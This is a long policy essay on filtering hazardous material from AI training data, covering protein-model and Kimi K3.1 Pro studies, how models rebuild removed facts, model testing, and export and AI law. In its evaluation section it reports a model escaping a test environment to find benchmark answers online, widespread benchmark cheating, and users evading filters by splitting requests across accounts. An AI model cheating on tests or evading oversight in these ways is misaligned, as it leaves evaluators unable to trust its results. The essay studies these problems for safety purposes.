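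In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The group, from the AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions, trained copies of ESM-2, an older, widely used protein model, from scratch in five sizes between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained some copies on all the data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every viral protein and similar proteins from other organisms, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people. The researchers then tested how well the models could fill in blanked-out parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and identify which parts of a folded protein touch.

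In the mutation test, they scored each model by how closely its ranking agreed with laboratory measurements, with 1 as perfect agreement. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196. Without viral proteins in the training data, it rose by only 0.071, about a third as much. For other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231. In the other two tests, filtering also hurt larger models more on viral proteins and did little or no damage elsewhere. This agrees with what Rathi and Radford found in text, although the two studies removed very different things.

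A narrow filter achieved a large part of the effect. In models with 650 million parameters, the strictest filter removed about 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest (4.8% versus 0.11%) but raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. When the researchers removed only some viruses from the training data, the models mostly lost ability on those viruses and kept it on the others.

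For sequence data, these results favour Bloomfield and colleagues over the National Academies on whether removing a narrow class of data can be enough. Maiwald and colleagues themselves suggest that controls on data from certain virus families would affect little besides those families. But this study removed only sequences, and the Biosecurity Data Levels put most weight on measurements of what viruses do.

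The averages also don't show how much the losses differed between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly three quarters of the measured loss on the fill-in test. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss in predicting mutations. A developer could therefore truthfully report that filtering reduced performance on viral proteins even if the model is hardly any worse on the virus a regulator has in mind, so the regulator should ask for results by family.

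Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, which is relatively weak on viral proteins even without filtering. Their tests measure prediction, and nobody has yet worked out how much a given loss of accuracy reduces the danger. They also found that further training can restore almost all of the lost performance with few resources, so filtering alone is a poor reason to release a model's weights. They suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data someone would need to retrain them.

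### Who filters, and who pays for it

Rathi and Radford write that most of the leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include large AI developers, reports that some but not all of its members' safety frameworks mention data filtering as a safeguard against biological misuse. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

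Companies' reports that they filter training data are hard to evaluate. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several companies' public statements up to August 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method, or with what effect. "We filter our training data" could describe a search for a hundred words or the removal of half the virology literature. A regulator could learn much more from the share of documents removed, the filter's threshold, its error rates on real documents, and the measured difference between the filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, even if both models are small.

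Anthropic published encouraging results on filtering in 2025 but later decided against relying on it for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote in a public post that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects. Removing enough to make a real difference, he wrote, would probably have meant losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen requests and answers, partly because it can update them when a new kind of attack appears. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the attempt was. His reasoning applies only to companies that keep their model weights private, since filtering is one of the few safeguards available for an open-weight model.

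Filtering harms some legitimate users much more than others. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter reduced performance in chemistry and biology first, and in Rathi and Radford's study, filtering aimed at medicine slightly reduced performance in biology. A novelist or a programmer would notice no difference. Filtering a biological model's data leaves its performance on other proteins intact, which is enough for most scientists, but a vaccine designer needs the model to work on the very proteins that were removed. Likewise, the half million harmless documents in the invented example are the ones that infectious disease doctors would miss most.

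Developers could reduce this drawback by making two versions. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users, and they found that a developer could add the missing material back without starting from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving a filtered model access to a restricted library when a trusted user is asking, so that its ability to use supplied information becomes an advantage. Both ideas require a way to decide whom to trust, which brings all the difficulties of managed access. They also suit only developers that host the model themselves, since a capable version released to a few thousand scientists would probably leak.

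Filtering is also slow to correct. A journal can withhold its next paper as soon as it learns of a new danger, but a developer who changes a filter has to train a new model before the change has any effect. If a result published in June makes a harmless-looking paper from 2019 hazardous, every model already trained on the 2019 paper keeps what it learned from it.

### Documents that are harmless one at a time

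Every filter described here scores one document, phrase or sequence at a time. If the merging company trained a model on its own files after removing every document that mentions the merger, the leave calendar, the hotel booking and the delivery note would all stay in, because none of them mentions it. The filter would have made no errors, but the training data would still contain everything needed to work out that the company will announce something in Lyon on Wednesday.

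Even a perfect filter would leave a dangerous combination of harmless documents in the training data, because it would remove only documents that are hazardous by themselves. In the example of a billion documents, the 100,000 hazardous ones were all of that kind, and the percentages described how well the filter found them. Documents that are dangerous only in combination would be counted as harmless. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that dangerous abilities can emerge from "combinations of seemingly benign training data", and experiments on finished models have begun to test how well models infer facts across documents.

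Broad filters offer some protection because they also remove many of the harmless pieces. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, used without the classifier, removed more than 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Most of those documents were probably innocuous, but removing them may have broken up some dangerous combinations. Adding a classifier restores the innocuous documents and whatever combinations they belong to. A more precise filter is therefore better for ordinary users but gives less protection against aggregate risk. *Deep Ignorance* cannot show how much less, because nearly all its test questions ask for single facts, and a model could fail every one of them and still be able to combine what it does know.

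Even a broad filter selects data by subject, so it can miss a combination whose pieces come from different subjects. A sensible list of hazardous terms would not include the general laboratory methods that every biology student learns, and a developer that removed all such methods from the training data would also remove the model's knowledge of biology.

Scoring documents in groups is infeasible. The ten million or so documents that the first pass flagged in the example form about 50 trillion pairs. A system that checked a million groups a second would need about a year and a half to check every pair, and more than five million years to check every set of three. It would also miss any combination that included a document the first pass had not flagged.

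Chen and colleagues suggest instead starting from an ability and tracing it back to the training data that contributed most to it, as do Rathi and Radford. Rathi and Radford point out that their own classifier recognises text about medicine, which is only a stand-in for text that makes a model better at medicine. Tracing could in principle find an important document on an apparently unrelated subject, which no list of terms would include. But it requires a model that already has the ability, so somebody would have to build the dangerous model first. It also credits each document separately. If an ability depends on two documents together, removing either one might be enough to remove the ability, or neither might stand out.

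## Testing whether a model has rebuilt what was removed

A filter's error rates describe the documents it removed, but they don't show what a model learned from the documents that remained. If the merging company trained a model on its filtered files, the company would have to question the finished model to find out whether it could name Wednesday.

A model can rebuild a missing fact during training, which stores the fact in its weights, or while answering a question, by recalling several related facts and working out the missing one from them. A test that catches one kind of rebuilding can miss the other.

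### An unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, the best-known experiment on joining facts during training, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. One example was that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement identified City 50337 as Paris.

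A single distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another known city gives a second circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance normally identifies the right one. So no single statement reveals the city, and deleting any one of the thousands of statements would make almost no difference. To make the task harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added small errors to the distances.

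After training, the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. They showed it none of the distances and did not let it reason in writing before answering. The model named the right city an average of 56% of the time. When it had to choose the country's typical food over those of neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the distances in the question instead of training it on them. This suggests that the trained model had worked out the city during training, not when it answered.

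In another task, the model trained only on single coin flips and had to say how biased the coin was. As with the pooled wheat plots, no single observation showed the pattern. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but the researchers could still tell from them which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

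Treutlein and colleagues were cautious about what this meant for safety. The models did badly on more complicated hidden facts, and the training data contained only hints, whereas in ordinary training the hints are scattered among billions of irrelevant documents. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that a real danger would require. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and both models are now long obsolete. The 56% result is therefore very weak evidence of what current models can do, but it does prove that deleting every explicit statement of a fact may not be enough.

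In a newer experiment, *Behemoth* (2026), models inferred less than one might expect. Researchers trained them on invented facts of the form "Mary works at Acme Corp", "Acme is located in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". A model that had learned to deduce people's towns from their employers would need almost no extra capacity for the towns, since a table of employers' locations takes up only about 40,000 bits. But the model could learn the facts accurately for only about 80,000 people, a third fewer than when the facts were unconnected, so it had apparently memorised many of the towns person by person.

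The two results may differ because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was, while everything in *Behemoth* was new to the model. If so, a model infers most easily when the hints point to something it has already learned a lot about. This is only a guess from two very different experiments, but it would be a problem for developers who filter training data, because a filtered model has still learned a lot of ordinary biology.

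Current models also have less need to infer anything during training, because they usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They can recall the pieces one at a time and combine them in that reasoning. The 2024 experiment did not allow models to write out their reasoning first.

### Facts that other facts imply

Researchers have studied this more closely in work on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. The usual methods train a model until it stops giving a chosen answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this superficial unlearning from deep unlearning, after which no one can deduce the answer from the facts left in the model either.

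Its example is an invented family. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model can still state that Camila is married to Xavier and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. A user who asks for those two facts can work out the one that was removed.

To check for this, a tester lists the facts that remain in the model, uses the rules of kinship to derive new ones, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the final list includes Wyatt as Camila's child, the unlearning was superficial. Removing either the marriage or the father blocks this inference, so the developer can choose the less useful fact, much as the reviewer in the example of four items chose what to withhold. But if the model also retains the facts that Wyatt has a sister, Ana, and that Camila is Ana's mother, the developer has a second inference to block. The model could also recover Wyatt's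 father from Ana's. Each removal may therefore require others, and the model loses more harmless knowledge every time.

The rules of kinship are not certain. Xavier may have had Wyatt with somebody else, so the related facts don't prove that Camila is the mother, though they are enough for a user who only needs a good guess. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) accounts for this uncertainty by asking a judge to reason step by step from the related facts to the removed one and to score from 0 to 5 how well those facts support it.

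*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that several studies have found that erased facts survive through logical links and paraphrases. Two widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, do not test whether related knowledge can reconstruct an erased fact. A good score on either shows only that the model no longer recites the fact.

Filtering has the same weakness when it removes only the documents that state a fact outright. It is also harder to check, because family relationships follow a dozen or so rules, while nobody has a complete list of rules for biology. A tester therefore cannot work out on paper everything the remaining documents imply. The practical alternative is to test what the model can infer.

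### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot published one of the few such comparisons for a leading model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, but kept general coding. Moonshot cut this data from both the text the model learned from and its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

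The version without the cuts therefore gained 57.2 points over K3, and the released version kept 47.7 of them, about five sixths. This suggests that most of the skill grew from material nobody had flagged. That is plausible because finding a flaw means working out what a program does rather than what its author intended, and a model can learn to do that from ordinary debugging. If so, Moonshot removed the documents about attacks but left the harmless pieces from which the model could rebuild the skill.

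Maier (2026) goes further, writing in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. But Maier also reports that Moonshot traced the skill partly to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, which somebody must have chosen. Moonshot cut those tasks, among other things, so the real puzzle is why the released version still did so well at hacking.

The model may simply have learned from hacking material that the filter missed. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the removal was. The model may also have inherited the knowledge from K3. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's main training on text. It therefore began with K3's weights and everything K3 had learned about hacking. Further practice at long coding tasks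 could then have taught it to use knowledge that K3 had but could not apply.

K3's score may also have been unusually low for such a capable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions one possible explanation, that Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused the company of doing so. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If that happened, part of the jump from 33.3% to 81% came from K3.1 Pro filling an artificial gap in its predecessor's knowledge of hacking.

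The effect of the removal is uncertain, because the test may have been very small. All four scores that Constantin gives, including 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek, match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts than without them. Two equally capable models that each solve about six tasks in seven would differ by two or more tasks about half the time. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the fall from 19 to 17.

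Moonshot could distinguish between some of these explanations by making the filter stricter. If the released version learned from hacking material the filter missed, its hacking score should fall further while its ordinary coding score stays the same. If the skill comes from general coding, both scores should fall together. Testing for inherited knowledge would cost far more, because Moonshot would have to filter the data and retrain the model from scratch.

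Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a more modest goal than removing the skill, because a model can meet it and still be very good at hacking. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's count, the cuts also moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it.

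The result may not carry over to biology. Code can be tested within seconds, so a model can practise thousands of times, while a biological experiment needs a laboratory and may take weeks. Removing a narrow class of viral proteins also left a clear gap in the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained.

### How to test a filtered model

A developer should begin by training two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, as the studies of filtering did. Comparing a new model with the previous one is a poor substitute because many other things change between releases, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Training a leading model twice is expensive, so most developers will train small pairs. GPT-4 joined hints better than GPT-3.5, so tests on small models may miss an ability that appears only in larger ones. Pairs of several sizes would at least show whether the gap between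 filtered and unfiltered models grows or shrinks with size.

The questions should require the model to join several facts, but the facts can be harmless. A developer can filter a harmless subject out of the training data, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, and then ask about conclusions that no remaining document states. It can also plant invented records in the data. For example, it could scatter the leave calendar, the hotel booking and the delivery note among millions of other documents and later ask the model when and where the company will make its announcement. Because the developer wrote the records, it knows that none of them gives the answer on its own. It should also plant a second puzzle with one record missing, since a model that solves it anyway is guessing or has found a clue the developer overlooked.

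It also helps to ask about each record separately. If the model recalls any one of three records 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will recall all three only about 51% of the time (0.8³). A score near 51% on the joined question would therefore mean that the model combines the facts almost perfectly but sometimes fails to recall one. A score of 10% would mean that it can recall the facts but has trouble combining them, and a later model may combine them more reliably.

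In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend testing for abilities rather than particular pathogens, partly because a list can give people a false sense of security. A developer that has filtered its training data has another reason to test for abilities. If the test is based on the same list of terms as the filter, it will cover only the material the developer knows it removed, and the model will look safer than it is.

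Testers should also make sure they don't mistake a refusal for missing knowledge, since a model may refuse to share knowledge it still has. NIST reports that when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, they switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models they compared it with.

Evaluators should run each test both without search tools, to measure what the weights hold, and with them, to measure what a user could get. The test without search has to be sealed, because a model may look up an answer it cannot work out. K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1% of passes by 22 models on a security benchmark involved cheating, some of it by web search. Forbidding or blocking cheating is not enough. In *Coding or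 Cheating?*, Gui (2026) hardened a coding test so that the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to recover them. Evaluators therefore also have to read the records of what the model did before counting a correct answer as knowledge.

### What a pass or a fail means

In the table, "yes" means that a model answers the joined questions well above the rate of guessing.

| Unfiltered twin | Filtered, no search | Filtered, with search | Likely meaning |
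|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The filter missed documents, or the model inferred the answer from the rest |
| Yes | No | Yes | The weights lost the knowledge, but the web supplies it |
| Yes | No | No | The filter worked, for this model and these questions |
| No | No | No | The test shows nothing about the filter |

A developer that gets the result in the top row should search the training data for a document that states the answer. If there is one, a better filter may help. Otherwise, the model probably joined the facts itself, and the developer would have to remove some of the harmless pieces, restrict access to the model or accept the risk. With planted records, the developer already knows that the model joined them, but this shows only that it can combine facts in general, not that the data contained a dangerous combination.

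A pass, the third row, is weaker evidence than a fail, because one correct answer proves that a model can do something, but many wrong answers don't prove that it can't. If a model answers all 100 questions wrongly, its true success rate on similar questions could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would get all 100 wrong about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰). A user who asked 50 times, with the same chance each time, would then get at least one right answer about 78% of the time, but would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones. Checking answers one at a time can also miss what a user learns by combining several of them.

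Even a convincing pass becomes outdated. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a set of demanding hacking scenarios. Within a few months, closed models solved some of them, and the open-weight K3 later did too. Scores of zero give no warning of such gains, so testers should also give credit for partly completed tasks, which can show progress before a model first completes one.

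Developers usually retest when they release a new model, but a model with search tools can improve without any change to its weights. If someone publishes the missing piece in June, a model that couldn't rebuild the hazardous knowledge in May may be able to in July. Developers should repeat the test regularly with search enabled, and promptly after any publication that experts think has changed what a reader could work out.

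## Who decides, and under what law

A test can show what a model is able to reconstruct, but someone still has to decide whether to release the model, just as someone has to decide whether to release a paper or a dataset. Often several people hold the same information, and any one of them can release it even if the others decide not to. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of publishing a result, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

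### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* how a harmful release can happen even when everyone who holds the information cares only about the common good. Each holder estimates the net benefit of release, and some estimates are too high. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for all of them. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

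Suppose releasing a piece of information is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each holder's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder will wrongly judge release to be worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder makes this mistake is about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten. If five holders follow a majority vote instead of each being free to release it alone, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 58% to about 3%. Both the added risk from more holders and the protection from voting are smaller in practice, because scientists who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes.

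Giving every reviewer a veto would block too many harmless papers. If ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a harmless paper about 65% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who hold hazardous knowledge share their reasons with each other, although the details they would have to share may be the hazard. If they can't share them, someone who is alone in wanting to publish should treat this as evidence that they have overestimated the benefits. Holders can also keep their own opinion but defer to a vote or an existing institution. If they can't communicate, they can defer to how they imagine a vote would go.

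Developers who choose their filters separately face the same problem, and aggregate risk makes it worse. If two facts are dangerous only together, and ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing to remove each fact, the chance that at least one model contains both is about 10%. But the chance that both facts survive, each in at least one model, is about 42% (0.65²), and a user with access to all ten models could combine them. Testing the models one by one would miss this. In the first of Anthropic's five cases, a platform was already sending a competitor's model the questions that Claude refused.

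### What each decider can see

| Decider | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Their own results in full | Their paper, until they submit it or talk about it |
| Journal editors | Manuscripts from many laboratories | Publication in their own journal |
| AI developers | Their own training data and users | Their own model, while they control the weights |
| Expert board | Whatever others send, sometimes including intelligence | Nothing, unless a law gives the board power |
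| Government | Intelligence and the research it funds | Mostly activity within its borders, and exports |

None of the decision-makers sees all the pieces. A board that could demand information from the others would come closest, but the American board that reviewed the bird flu papers could neither demand papers nor block them.

Conscientious authors can still be poor judges of their own work. Ron Fouchier sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and used the code when he began his bird flu project. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, says that such a code makes people think but does not tell them whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

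Editors can compare papers from different laboratories, and a group of journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen for dangerous ones. But an author can still take a rejected paper elsewhere. Editors may also be reluctant to withhold a paper without a practical way to get it to legitimate researchers, as researchers who surveyed 127 editors in 27 countries predicted (cited in Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*).

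A government can overrule all of these people, but only in its own country. If 19 governments forbid publishing something and a twentieth allows it, it can be published there and reach readers in the other 19 countries.

### American law and published research

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson found in 1982 that much technology was leaking, but that open science had contributed little. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189, followed this finding. It keeps fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and defines it as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security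 requires control over federally funded university research, the funding agency is supposed to classify the research, preferably before awarding the grant.

The directive gives scientists a clear rule, but it applies to each project separately. Agencies must review their grants periodically, but no official is responsible for assessing what ten unclassified projects reveal together. The directive also does not cover an unfunded scholar who combines the published results.

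The directive also allows restrictions under other statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned universities that this was a loophole. Export control is the most important of the other legal tools, but it mostly exempts published work too. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (2026), the current American rule, unclassified technology is exempt once it is publicly available without restriction, such as in a library, at an open conference or on a website. The exemption also covers a manuscript or dataset that a scientist submits to a journal intending it to become public.

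The rule does not mention compilations. If every item is published, the collection is exempt unless the compiler has added controlled information that is still private. Even then, the compiler can usually make the collection exempt by publishing all of it. A scientist may therefore need a licence to send an annotated collection to five colleagues abroad but not to post it publicly.

Two kinds of material stay controlled even after publication: some encryption software, and files that are ready to load into a machine that makes a gun. The gun files stay controlled even if anyone can download them, because they take so little work to use. A similar rule could cover pathogen data already combined, labelled and prepared for training a model. It would be one of the few rules aimed at the labour a compilation saves. But the separate sources would stay public, so Quist's objection to guarding what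 an adversary can collect would apply in full.

### China's draft

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes a ban for models trained on "core data" and restrictions for those trained on "important data".

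The draft therefore treats a model as a carrier of its training data, which the American rule on published technology does not. But its two grades cover only models trained on data that were already sensitive, not a model that worked out something equally dangerous from ordinary documents. The draft could still restrict such a model under other thresholds, none of which measures what the model has combined: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

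China's proposed AI export controls would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). 荣 expects the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to face no real restriction, although both have more than two trillion parameters. The consultation closed on November 15.

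### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government tried to use export law to control Fouchier's bird flu paper. Slides published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021) show that the American dispute surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as their only tool. On March 7, 2012, the health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union (CIDRAP, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012).

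The minister relied on a 2009 EU regulation on goods and technology with both civil and military uses. The regulation covered highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the information needed to produce them, and emailing such information out of the EU counted as an export. *Science*, an American journal, had accepted the paper for review. Enemark calls this the first case in Europe in which scientists needed an export permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal.

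Fouchier first planned to publish without an export permit (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. On April 23, thirty experts met at the foreign ministry in The Hague, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, staff of both journals, and officials from Indonesia, Vietnam and the United States. The organisers did not ask them for a recommendation, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to the Dutch parliament. Fouchier then applied for the permit under protest, and Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible, granted it on April 27.

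Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, wanted to establish that he had never needed an export licence. The government rejected its objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the district court in Haarlem. The export regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Fouchier's lawyer claimed both exemptions, arguing that the methods were well known and that the team had only wanted to understand how the virus spreads among mammals.

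On September 20, 2013, the court rejected both claims. It read the exemptions narrowly because it considered preventing the spread of weapons a priority of the regulation. It found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by selecting and describing the genetic changes that mattered, and that *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper suggested the work was new. It also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research.

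In its finding about selection, the court came close to recognising aggregate risk, as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case, and the finding has the same weakness as his. Fouchier had selected the changes by doing new experiments, so the court did not have to rule on someone who only selects from published papers, and a review article might well have stayed exempt.

In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the export rules applied. It held that Fouchier, who had received his licence, had suffered no damage and had nothing left to sue over, so the lower court should not have considered the merits. In October the government told parliament that the judgment left export control intact and that researchers must check before publishing whether they need a licence (Ziengs and Schippers (2015), in *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister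 van Volksgezondheid*). Van der Bruggen also thought the old rules still applied in practice. To have a court examine them, a scientist would have to sue before applying for a licence or after being refused one, and either could delay publication for years. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions, so it is still undecided whether the export rules apply.

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wanted a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. The government declined in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office is independent and dual use involves much more than exports. A permanent commission would also have seen many projects over the years, giving it a better chance of noticing two whose results could be dangerous in combination.

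Enemark regrets that Dutch officials could only ban the paper or allow full publication. He proposes a permit for sending the complete findings to a list of named scientists. To avoid suspicion between governments, officials would also send the findings to diplomats from all of the more than 180 member states of the Biological Weapons Convention. This would give the details to any member government that wanted a weapon.

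### AI laws

AI laws apply closer to the point where a model combines information, but none specifies what developers must leave out of their training data. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes nearest. It is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories record where their training data came from, how they selected it and how they looked for unsuitable sources, and they provide these records to regulators on request. For the most capable models, they must also assess the risk of helping with biological weapons and reduce it where necessary. The code lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard but does not specify what to filter or how thoroughly. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of training content, largely so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights.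 Such a summary could list many individually harmless sources without showing that their contents could be dangerous in combination.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require similar frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

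These laws mainly hold companies to their own plans. If a developer's framework includes tests of whether a model can combine harmless facts into something dangerous, California can hold the company to those tests and an Illinois auditor can check that it runs them. A company whose framework omits aggregate risk can comply fully without ever looking for it.

SB 53 also excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The law does not expressly settle whether this exclusion covers an answer assembled from public pieces. A company could argue that it does because every sentence of the answer is already on the internet, and a regulator could reply that nobody has published the assembled answer in a similar form. The regulator's reading makes more sense, since otherwise the exclusion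 would cover nearly everything a model learned from public text.

The two federal bills from March 2025 would create an independent board to review risky experiments. According to Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, a bipartisan Senate bill would expand screening at companies that make DNA but has not moved since January. None of these bills would control which biological data a developer may use for training, and the Pathogen Data Board is still a proposal. On October 6, 2026, President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi points out that it largely leaves the companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

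### Lists that nobody can publish

Any rule about what to exclude has to be turned into a list before software or a busy reviewer can apply it. Publishing a precise list of hazardous papers or combinations would spare an attacker most of the searching, and so create the kind of compilation the list was meant to prevent. If the list is kept secret, the people it affects cannot check it.

Governments have long experience of deciding what to keep secret. Officials classify documents using guides that specify what is secret, and agencies often keep the guides secret too. Executive Order 13526 offers some protection against mistakes. People authorised to hold a classified document may challenge its status without punishment and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Outsiders can ask for a review of a document, but they have to know enough about it to describe it. A virologist whose papers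 a developer has filtered out has neither right and will probably never learn that the papers were excluded.

Companies that make DNA to order check each order against databases of dangerous sequences and verify the customer. Many entries come from public genomes of organisms on public lists, so the database would tell an attacker little new. Hazards that are not on any public list are harder to handle. SecureDNA, a free screening service that Kevin Esvelt helped found, uses encryption so that DNA companies can check orders against its list of hazards without being able to read the list, and the service cannot read the orders. Customers whose orders are refused at least know about the refusal and can ask for a person to review it. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that databases may miss some hazards and that some companies don't screen at all, because the law does not require it.

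AI developers could share a list through an industry body like the Forum, whose members already exchange some safety information. That would solve the problem of ten separate filters, since no model would be unusually permissive, but any mistake in the list would affect all ten models. If the list wrongly covered a branch of vaccine research, every model would be bad at it, and a scientist could not switch to a competitor. Developers outside the group would not have the list, and each new member would increase the risk of a leak.

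Sharing information about users might be more useful against aggregate risk. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that people can get past filters by splitting a request into harmless steps or spreading it over several accounts. If they use several companies, only someone who can compare the companies' records would notice. Sharing this information, however, would create a private body that watches scientists across every major service, and courts and legislatures could not readily examine its mistakes.

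Secrecy can be limited to the most dangerous items. The Biosecurity Data Levels describe kinds of data without naming those items, so anyone can debate the levels in public. An independent reviewer could then inspect the secret list, hear appeals, and publish how many entries it has and how many turned out to be wrong.

### The case for openness

Nearly everyone who reads a paper about a virus wants to understand, prevent or treat a disease, and nobody knows in advance which reader will need which paper. When an official withholds a result, nobody can identify the vaccine that a stranger in another country would have developed from it, though the official can describe the attack that withholding it might have prevented. Publishing results also lets other researchers correct mistakes like the one that secrecy helped to prolong in the botulinum case.

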